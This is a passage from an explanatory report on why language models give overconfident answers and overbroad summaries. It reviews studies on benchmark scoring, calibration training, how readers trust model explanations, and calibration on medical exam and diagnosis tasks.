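This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3. A model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with an 80% chance gains 0.2. (The 2025 paper prints the cost at this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

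| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Expected score if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | p | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2p − 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 4p − 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 10p − 9 | −3.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still lead the grader to score "I don't know" below a fair answer with some false statements.

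OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns here show the results of applying the scoring rules to 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points with no penalty | Points if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −56 |

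o4-mini ranks slightly ahead on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors as the other model. Neither model would have earned a positive score with the penalty, but their instructions didn't mention one.

The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks made models overconfident. Vempala, who co-wrote the research, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, which is equally consistent with the argument about benchmarks and the one about human raters.

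Training experiments provide better evidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares different rewards for training three small models. Qwen 2.5 3B ended up overconfident when rewarded only for correct answers, and well calibrated when the reward used the Brier score. The other models and datasets showed a similar trend, except for one combination in which many answers were badly formatted. Rewarding accuracy alone can therefore lead to overconfidence, even without human raters.

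The scoring argument better explains why models answer instead of declining than why they state such high confidence. A benchmark that ignores confidence rewards guessing, but it gives a guess the same score whether the model states 20% or 95% confidence in it. The argument also does little to explain overly broad summaries, because these benchmarks don't check whether a claim is broader than its source supports.

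*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* helps explain why models' stated confidence stays high. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics questions from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and confidence was usually high even when the answer was wrong.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using answers the model has produced, so it has little effect on confidence figures that the model almost never gives. Let π be the probability that the model gives a particular figure, u the average reward for that figure and J the average reward over all figures. The strength of the adjustment towards the figure is

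adjustment = π × (u − J).

For the same difference in reward, training moves a model towards stating 30% confidence only a hundredth as much if it gives that figure once in 1,000 answers as if it gives it once in ten. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with a reward based on the Brier score, its calibration error (ECE) fell, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, didn't rise. The model had only shifted between a few common confidence figures.

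### Neglecting the extremes of an estimate

Epstein and colleagues propose a separate cause for the narrow ranges that models give around numerical estimates. They call it the "perception tunnel", and present it as an assumption. Suppose the model's computation contains a full range of possible answers with a probability for each. On each request, according to the theory, the model uses only a randomly placed slice of that range, which holds a share β of the total probability, and treats the slice as the whole. When a user asks for a 99% range, the model gives the middle 99% of the slice. If the full set of probabilities is accurate, then

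coverage = β × requested level.

Coverage can never exceed β, whatever confidence level the user requests. This would explain why models' coverage hardly improves when researchers ask for more certainty. If β is 0.65, for example, coverage should be about 59% for 90% ranges, 62% for 95% ranges and 64% for 99% ranges. GPT-4o mini's actual coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%.

A model that gave ranges of roughly the same width for every request would produce much the same pattern. But the tunnel theory also predicts that the ranges will shift when someone repeats the question, because the slice moves. If the ranges barely shifted, that would be evidence against the theory. Epstein and colleagues prove that, if the theory is right, combining the end points of many such ranges would recover the missing extremes.

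The theory applies only to numerical ranges, so it can't explain why a model is 99% confident in a wrong name or why a summary leaves out a dose.

### Missing an error or failing to report it

*Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a column from the Association for Psychological Science, presents two rival explanations for a model's overconfidence. The model may fail to monitor itself and so have no internal sign that its answer is wrong, or it may have a sign that doesn't affect what it writes because it has a habit of pleasing people. The model's stated confidence would be too high in either case, so only other evidence could distinguish the two explanations.

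| Evidence | If the model misses its errors | If the model doesn't report them |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | About as high for wrong answers as for right ones | Lower for wrong answers |
| Repeated sampling | The same wrong answer keeps appearing | Wrong answers vary |
| Training that rewards accurate confidence | Stated confidence still can't separate right from wrong | Stated confidence soon separates them |

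Existing results suggest two explanations for overconfidence. Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, so models' text leaves out some of the available information about whether an answer is right. But GPT-4.1 often repeated the same wrong answer to a science question, which looks more like a failure to detect the error. Both may well happen in the same model on different questions.

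Wang and colleagues' work also suggests that models have some information about whether their answers are right that they don't report in their stated confidence. They first trained models to use the whole confidence scale and then applied reinforcement learning. The models' stated confidence became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, the first stage used examples of right and wrong answers, so it may have taught the models to recognise errors they had previously missed.

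*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the preference for high confidence ratings in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B to a small part of each network. Each model answered factual questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced confidently wrong answers with the correct ones and compared the model's internal activity in the two cases. Removing less than 0.6% of the possible connections between components eliminated 74 to 79% of the preference for high ratings. Adjusting ten components reduced Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE) on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11.

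These results show that a fairly small mechanism inflates stated confidence, but they don't show that the models had detected their errors. To find the mechanism, Zhao and colleagues selected cases in which a model's preference for high confidence figures was stronger for its own wrong answer than for the correct one. Lowering every confidence figure would also reduce ECE in an overconfident model. In Llama, the adjustment with the lowest ECE (0.018) had a worse Brier score than a milder one (0.161 against 0.146), which suggests that the stronger adjustment made confidence less informative.

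Models can detect spin in abstracts when asked to look for it, so a model that broadens a claim in a summary might still detect the change if given the summary alongside the abstract. Researchers could test this by having the same model write summaries and then check them against the abstracts.

### Why asking for accuracy might backfire

When Peters and Chin-Yee gave models the accuracy prompt, which included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies", most of them overgeneralised more. The researchers suggest that this instruction caused "ironic rebound", where people who try not to think of something, such as a white bear, think of it more. They add that nobody has tested whether this explains their result.

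Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, studied a simpler version of the effect in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Their prompts named a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word, and then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most of the models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of text. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no difference. But any mention of a word can make it more likely for a while, so this comparison can't show that forbidding the word caused the difference.

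Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared prompts that forbid a concept with prompts that simply mention it. In Llama 3.1 8B, forbidden concepts left clear traces in the model's internal activity, much stronger than when the prompt omitted the concept. But the traces were generally no stronger than after a plain mention, and the model's average attention to the concept was slightly lower than after a mention. These results give little support to the idea that forbidding a concept makes it more prominent than mentioning it does.

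Forbidding a kind of mistake is also very different from forbidding a word. A model can write "The drug is effective" without using the word "inaccuracy", and it may not treat the change from "was" to "is" as inaccurate. Rebound doesn't seem to be a general property of language models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened fewer abstracts with the accuracy prompt than with the plain request.

The effect may have more ordinary causes. The accuracy prompt may have produced longer summaries, which had more chances to include a broad claim, and one was enough for a summary to count as generalised. If each sentence had a 10% chance of containing a broad claim, independently of the others, 41% of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one, compared with 57% of eight-sentence summaries. The prompt may also have made the style more authoritative, much as telling a model to answer as an expert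 raises its stated confidence. Chance could also explain part of the effect, since the estimate was imprecise and came from a single wording of the prompt.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving each model three instructions of similar length: "do not introduce any inaccuracies", "keep every claim within the limits of the study", and a neutral request about format. If ironic rebound were the cause, the first instruction should produce more broad claims than the other two, even among summaries of the same length.

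## How do readers take broad claims and confident answers?

Overbroad summaries and overconfident answers do harm only if readers trust them. In experiments, laypeople read research conclusions more broadly than specialists did, and people who saw a model's explanations could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Readers also tended to give lower ratings to some of the cautious wording that could have helped them, which matters because developers train models on people's ratings.

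### Laypeople, specialists and models

Most readers of a summary see a conclusion without the study behind it. Peters and colleagues recreated this situation by asking 432 people to rate 18 one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The group included 192 laypeople with at most a bachelor's degree, 136 psychologists and 65 biomedical researchers. Peters and colleagues also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

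Each person read six conclusions written as generics, six in the past tense and six with a hedge ("the study suggests that" in four, "might" in two). They rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it (its impact). The table shows by how many points each group's ratings of generics differed from laypeople's.

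| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

DeepSeek rated generic claims, such as "statins reduce", about one point broader than the biomedical researchers did. A scientist who writes such a claim may mean something narrower than a lay reader understands, and a model's ratings are broader still.

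The specialists may have been cautious because they noticed broad wording and distrusted it. Peters and colleagues' results fit this explanation better than the other one they considered, that specialists read generics as if they already contained the usual qualifications. If specialists read them that way, adding a qualification should change their ratings little, but psychologists' ratings of scope fell further than laypeople's when the wording became more cautious.

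The researchers also suggest that knowledge of the field matters more than a higher degree, since scientists from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople. But there were only about 20 of these scientists, and their estimated difference from laypeople on scope (−0.23) was not much smaller than the psychologists'. A larger sample might have shown that they were similarly cautious.

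It's also unclear exactly what the scope ratings measure. Someone who rates "statins reduce" as applying to everyone may believe that it does, or may only be reporting what the sentence means. The study's questions did not separate these possibilities or cover whether people already knew the findings.

### What a model's rating means

Peters and colleagues treat ChatGPT-5's high credibility ratings as response patterns that come from training and that repeated chats can show to be stable. The ratings don't show that ChatGPT-5 believes research more readily than people do.

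Some of the high ratings may be reasonable, because DeepSeek's answers often cited related findings or a scientific consensus. A conclusion supported by many studies deserves more credibility than one sentence can convey.

The ratings also predict only imperfectly what a model will write. Peters and colleagues described a treatment with a statistically significant, medium-sized effect, and asked people and models which of four sentences would report it best. Only 6% of people chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", while ChatGPT-5 chose it in 52% of its responses. DeepSeek had rated generics as applying more widely than ChatGPT-5 had, yet it chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" in 56% of its responses, as did 64% of people.

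The reasons differed too. People often called the generic overconfident, while ChatGPT-5's responses described it as confident, direct and "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use".

### Past tense and hedges

Across all participants, including the models, cautious wording made conclusions seem narrower. Cautious use of the past tense raised credibility slightly, while hedges lowered it.

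These averages combine laypeople and specialists, who responded differently. The last four rows give rough estimates for each group, based on the published group differences and group sizes. All figures are changes in points from the generic version.

| Wording and readers | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense, all participants | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hedged, all participants | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
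| Past tense, laypeople (estimate) | −0.24 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Hedged, laypeople (estimate) | −0.24 | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| Past tense, biomedical researchers (estimate) | −0.48 | +0.22 | +0.07 |
| Hedged, biomedical researchers (estimate) | −0.35 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

The past tense seems to have made claims more credible mainly to specialists. Laypeople found "was effective" about as credible as "is effective", and rated it only a quarter of a point narrower in scope. Many lay readers will therefore apply a finding widely even when a summary keeps the past tense.

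By the same estimate, changing a generic to the past tense hardly altered the models' ratings of scope (−0.04 for ChatGPT-5 and +0.04 for DeepSeek), while hedges lowered their ratings about as much as laypeople's. The small effect of tense may be related to models' tendency to change "was" to "is" in summaries, but nobody has tested the connection.

People found hedged claims less credible, which seems to conflict with their preference for "this study suggests". Peters and colleagues think "might" was responsible, since many people disliked it. One wrote that a researcher "doesn't need any study at all to say that". However, "might" appeared in only a third of the hedged conclusions. If "suggests" had no effect on credibility, "might" would have had to lower it by 0.42 points to produce the average fall of 0.14. That is possible, but the researchers did not report the two hedges separately.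 People may also recommend a wording as good practice and still find it less convincing.

### How much readers trust an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge from the text alone whether a model's answer is right. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities, which participants couldn't see.

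GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three are old models. The "matched wording" column comes from a second experiment, described below.

| Model and measure | Token probabilities | Readers, default explanation | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
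| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUROC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUROC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUROC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the default explanations, readers' AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was about 0.6, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model's token probabilities separated the two much better, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers to doubt. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better than others.

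Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions probably exaggerated this. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a broader sample, so a reader used to a chatbot's ordinary performance would expect too much of it on these. But the selection doesn't explain the poor AUROC, because the token probabilities scored higher on the same questions.

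A second experiment varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. With the long explanations, their average AUROC was 0.54, compared with 0.57 when they saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

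Readers did respond to expressions of doubt, rating answers that began "I am sure" as most likely to be correct, "I am somewhat sure" as less likely and "I am not sure" as least likely. Steyvers and Peters cite research showing that models translate such phrases into numbers much as people do. The main problem is therefore that a model's wording often doesn't match its chance of being right.

To see what better wording could achieve, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings from cases in which the wording happened to match the token probability. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above that. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved (last column of the table). The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, so the improvement is somewhat overstated. But averaged over all the cut-offs they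 tried for GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.649 and the ECE 0.203, both better than with the default explanations.

However, matched wording didn't help people answer the multiple-choice questions. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right only 33% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one. A doctor who can look up the trial is better able to find the right answer than someone who knows only what the chatbot wrote.

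### What "I'm not sure" changes

Small differences in wording can greatly change whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's". They still relied on it 68% of the time when it began with "I would answer it's", which makes no strong claim to certainty.

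In a larger experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use the internet to find or check answers. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in 2023. Half of these answers were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, worded in the first person for one group and impersonally for the other.

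| | No AI answers | No doubt expressed | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct final answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

When the AI system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and their accuracy rose by about nine percentage points. Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects on both, and neither effect was statistically significant. People without the AI system did best. They used their own internet searches for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% among people who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt.

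The expressions of doubt appeared at random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. They seem to have helped by making people more careful. In the first-person group, doubt raised accuracy by 8.4 points on questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points on those it got right. If the AI is right on a share r of questions, the overall effect of random doubt is

change in accuracy = 8.4 × (1 − r) − 3.0 × r.

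This is positive when r is below about 74%. A more accurate system that expressed doubt at random could therefore do more harm than good. The threshold is rough because the estimates behind it are imprecise. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that doubt would be more useful if it appeared mostly on wrong answers.

Most participants thought the system expressed doubt because it had trouble answering the question. A few thought there were other reasons, such as avoiding liability or appearing more human. A reader who thinks "I'm not sure" is a legal formality has little reason to check the answer.

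*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. It also cites evidence that confidence scores can help users calibrate their trust without improving their decisions, because users can't tell which answers with the same score are right. But according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), citations can increase trust even when they give an answer little support.

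Users may not know how to use a displayed confidence figure. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of medical questions, some participants complained that they didn't understand how the system determined its certainty. Many checked answers even when the system displayed no uncertainty, because they already knew that AI makes mistakes, while others simply trusted the system.

General warnings seem to affect attitudes more than they help with particular decisions. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that information about risks lowered people's trust in language models for health questions. But their confidence in deciding when to use one hardly differed, at 3.85 out of 5 with the information and 3.97 without it. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so readers can't use it to decide which answers to check.

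### Can readers tell who wrote a summary?

Readers could be more careful with a summary if they knew a model had written it, but they may be unable to tell. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed 69 people with machine-learning expertise three versions of research paper abstracts. One was the human-written original. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, produced the other two, one by editing the original and one by writing a new abstract from the full paper.

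About half of the participants had to guess which kind of abstract they were reading. They were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), close to the 33% expected by chance. They recognised 3 of the 33 abstracts that the model had written from scratch and mistook 20 for purely human work. Even so, they reported moderate confidence in their guesses. Some attributed complicated phrases or awkward grammar to a model when a person had written them.

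When participants saw all three versions together, they chose the model-edited one 45% of the time and each of the others slightly over a quarter of the time. This preference came mainly from participants who knew who had written each version. They chose the edited one 55% of the time, while those who had to guess showed no significant preference.

Trust followed a similar pattern. On a scale from −2 to 2, people who knew the source gave average trust ratings of 0.83 to edited abstracts, 0.78 to human ones and 0.54 to model-written ones. People who had to guess gave lower ratings of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.51 respectively, which were not significantly different from zero. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that disclosing a model's role may itself increase trust, though they cite many studies in which disclosure reduced it. Their evidence for an increase is weak, because a rating significantly above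 zero in one group but not in the other doesn't establish a difference between the groups.

The study did not check whether the abstracts were accurate or made broader claims than the papers supported. Machine-learning specialists may also differ from patients or investors, who usually know less about the subject and the models.

### What readers' ratings would reward

None of these studies trained a model on its readers' reactions, but their results suggest what such training could encourage. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people gave more correct answers when the AI system's responses included "I'm not sure, but" than with either of the other versions, yet they least wanted to use the version with that phrase. A developer who trained a model on that preference would be training it to leave out the wording that helped most. Such training could also encourage longer explanations. Steyvers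 and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer them, although in their own experiment the extra length only made readers more confident.

For summaries, the effect would depend on who rates them. If biomedical researchers reward credibility, they should favour past-tense claims over generic ones. Laypeople would have little reason to do so, since they rated both as about equally credible and generic claims as slightly higher in impact. Both groups rated hedged claims as less credible, so training on either group's ratings might lead a model to drop "suggests" or "might", even when the evidence warrants doubt. However, people who choose between whole summaries may weigh these qualities differently from people who rate single sentences.

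Doubt expressed impersonally did not reduce people's wish to use Kim and colleagues' system, though its benefit was smaller and uncertain. The timing of the ratings may also matter, because participants rated the system before the researchers reminded them that some of its answers might have been wrong. People who had seen which answers were wrong might have valued the expressions of doubt more.

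## What are the risks in healthcare?

A fault in a model's answer can harm a patient only if someone acts on it. A clinician, or a patient acting without one, may rely on a summary that leaves out a trial's dose or patient group, or may trust a confident answer that is wrong. Researchers have measured these faults in detail and have run several trials of people using models for medical decisions. Few of these studies followed real patients, so the claim that the faults lead to injury is mostly an inference.

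| Path to harm | What studies have shown | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician relies on a broad summary | Models often drop doses, durations and patient groups | That the summary changes treatment and harms someone |
| A clinician trusts a confident wrong answer | Models can be almost as confident when wrong as when right, and wrong advice can mislead clinicians | That the model's confidence is what misleads them |
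| A patient relies on a chatbot | Chatbots give some poor answers with few caveats, and people who use them often misjudge a medical scenario | How often real patients get worse care as a result |

### From a broad summary to a treatment decision

Some doctors already receive summaries written by a model, such as those in the *Trial Files* newsletter. Peters and Chin-Yee showed that several models often broaden a trial's conclusions, but they didn't study what doctors do after reading them. For a broad summary to harm a patient, several things have to happen in turn:

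P(harm) = P(broad) × P(used) × P(outside) × P(worse).

P(broad) is the chance that the summary claims more than the trial found, and P(used) is the chance that a clinician then relies on it without checking. P(outside) is the chance that the patient, dose or duration falls outside what the investigators tested. P(worse) is the chance that the treatment is then worse than the alternative.

Suppose these chances are 50%, 20%, 10% and 10% (the numbers are invented). One summary in 1,000 would then lead to harm. If the model broadened 89% of its summaries instead of 50%, fewer than two in 1,000 would lead to harm. Counting broad summaries measures only the first of these chances, so it can't show how many patients are at risk. Even a small rate could harm many people if thousands of clinicians used the same model.

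Other sources in the clinic often supply what a summary leaves out, so the risk is probably greatest when they don't. A doctor who reads that dulaglutide is "effective and safe" for young people will probably still see the 1.5 mg limit on the label before prescribing it. But if the summary omits that the drug was compared with a placebo, the label is less likely to help a doctor who is choosing between dulaglutide and another active drug.

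Expertise may also protect doctors from overly broad summaries, since specialists in Peters and colleagues' survey interpreted broad conclusions more narrowly than laypeople did. If that caution depends on knowing the field, a cardiologist might read a summary about heart drugs more cautiously than one about psychiatry.

### Confidence on medical exam questions

Much of the evidence on whether models' confidence matches their accuracy in medicine comes from exam questions, because they are easy to mark. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, from MedMCQA, a collection drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. After each answer, the model rated its certainty from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain").

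| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but the second-worst expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE varied even more between specialties than between models, with means ranging from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. A public health doctor would not see this overconfidence in an average over all of medicine.

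Boie and colleagues suggest that preventive medicine requires more interpretation and may have less clear-cut answers, but they did not control for the difficulty or style of the questions. The threefold difference is also a rough estimate, because each specialty had only 100 questions. If a perfectly calibrated model got 90% of its answers right and spread its answers evenly over three confidence bins, chance alone would give it an ECE of about 0.04. The score for skin is therefore about as low as could be expected on this test.

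*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 older models on 655 licensing exam questions from five specialties, plus two GPT-4 rephrasings of each, for 1,965 in total. Each model divided 100% confidence among four answer options. Confidence averaged 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones, so it gave almost no help in deciding which answers to check. The largest gap for any model was 5.9 percentage points, for Llama 3 70B.

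| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | −4.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | −10.8 points |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | +18.1 points |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 86.5% | +27.4 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 82.3% | +33.3 points |
| Qwen2 7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | +29.5 points |

Less accurate models tended to be more confident. The most accurate ones were underconfident, perhaps partly because the prompt made them divide their confidence among all the options.

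### Does an ECE of 0.10 mean one confident error in ten?

Boie and colleagues write that an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 means confidently wrong recommendations in at least one in ten decisions. This doesn't follow, because ECE measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, whether confidence is too high or too low. A model that always states 85% confidence and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of 0.10, but only one in 20 of its answers is wrong. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0, although one in ten of its answers is wrong.

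Omar and colleagues' results for GPT-4o show that a model can have a high expected calibration error (ECE) without being overconfident overall. GPT-4o's average confidence was 0.108 below its accuracy on their questions. ECE can't be smaller than that gap, so it must have been at least 0.108.

If all of the error is overconfidence, part of the inference holds. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so

share of wrong answers = 1 − accuracy ≥ mean confidence − accuracy.

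A model that is overconfident by 10 points therefore gets at least one answer in ten wrong, but it may not have given those wrong answers with high confidence. For example, a model that always states 60% confidence and is right half the time is overconfident by 10 points.

The one-in-ten figure may be about right for Gemini 2.5, which had an accuracy of 90.4% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was 99.8%. It would then have given nearly all of its wrong answers, 9.6% of the total, with almost complete certainty.

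Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, use a measure that counts such errors directly. The unsafe confident error rate (UCER) is the share of all answers that are wrong and have a stated confidence of at least τ, a threshold the researcher chooses:

UCER = (wrong answers with confidence ≥ τ) / (all answers).

If a model gets 12 of 100 answers wrong and assigns at least 90% confidence to 7 of those 12, its UCER at the 90% threshold is 7%.

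When researchers don't report UCER, the Brier score still puts an upper limit on it. Each wrong answer with confidence of τ or more adds at least τ² to the total squared error, so UCER can't exceed the Brier score divided by τ². *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of autoimmune blistering diseases of the mouth, reports a Brier score of 0.104 for Claude Opus 4.7, so at most 0.104 / 0.9², or 13%, of the model's diagnoses could be wrong at 90% confidence or more. Boie and colleagues' reasoning would instead take the model's ECE of 0.251 to mean that at least a quarter of its diagnoses were confidently wrong.

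Claude put only 88 of its 200 answers in the highest of three confidence categories, while Gemini 3 Pro put 128 there. Gemini's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.083, much lower than Claude's, but its Brier score of 0.109 was almost the same as Claude's. Claude's higher ECE may therefore come largely from underconfidence.

### When information is missing or misleading

Tahermazandarani and colleagues took 500 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedMCQA and replaced each correct answer with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small open models. Some models often chose the new option, while others kept giving wrong answers with high confidence.

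The option's wording may have made the test harder than necessary. A doctor who knows the right diagnosis but can't find it in the list has enough information, and would look for "none of these". Some models may have rejected the new option for the same reason.

In a second test, the researchers kept the right answer and added warnings to the prompt, such as "some clinical details may be incomplete". GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, and its confidence was slightly too low throughout. The stable accuracy is unsurprising because the warnings removed no information from the questions.

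*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) presents 100 questions in which a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer. One describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, which normally suggests a possible bleed in the brain, but who has no brain. Asked about a patient with amputated limbs, OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a specialised cuff, but no such cuff exists.

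Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52%, and o1 got 48%. Even the best models were overconfident, judging by how often their answers agreed across 15 attempts, and the smaller models were more so. On 8 of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 was wrong in at least 11 of the 15 attempts, so asking it again would usually have produced another wrong answer.

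The researchers designed the questions to mislead models, so 52% doesn't estimate accuracy on ordinary patients. The models tested are also much less capable than those now in use. The study shows that models that score well on standard exams can still make confident mistakes in unusual cases, which is often when a doctor would want a second opinion.

Some newer models have similar trouble with images. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 94 quiz cases from a Korean ultrasound society. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best calibrated model in Boie and colleagues' study, got only 49% right at the first attempt. Its lowest ECE across several ways of measuring confidence was 0.192, more than three times its ECE on the exam questions.

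Gemini 3 Pro did better, getting 74% right. On a typical case, 59% of the quiz's human users, mainly radiologists and trainees, had chosen the right answer. A radiologist could reasonably value Gemini's opinion, but the confidence it stated with its first answer barely helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

The gap between confidence in right and wrong answers was just as small in a more urgent task. *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* tested models on heart tracings from patients who might have had a blocked coronary artery. Gemini's average confidence was 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong. Its Brier score was 0.400, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50% confidence. That score implies that almost half of its readings were wrong. ChatGPT was less confident, averaging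 75.1% when right and 72.7% when wrong, and its Brier score was 0.230.

### Naming a diagnosis and listing the alternatives

A doctor usually starts with a list of possible causes, called a differential diagnosis, and narrows it as test results arrive. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 published cases, following the same steps. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.

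According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the hospital group's account of the study, all the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had full information, but they often failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis.

The scoring explains part of that failure rate. On each question, the model had to select every option that applied, and one omission or wrong inclusion counted as failure. A model that judged each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would fail 83% of the questions (1 − 0.8⁸). When scored by the proportion correct instead, differential diagnosis was about 21 points below final diagnosis, which is a real weakness but a much smaller one than the failure rates suggest.

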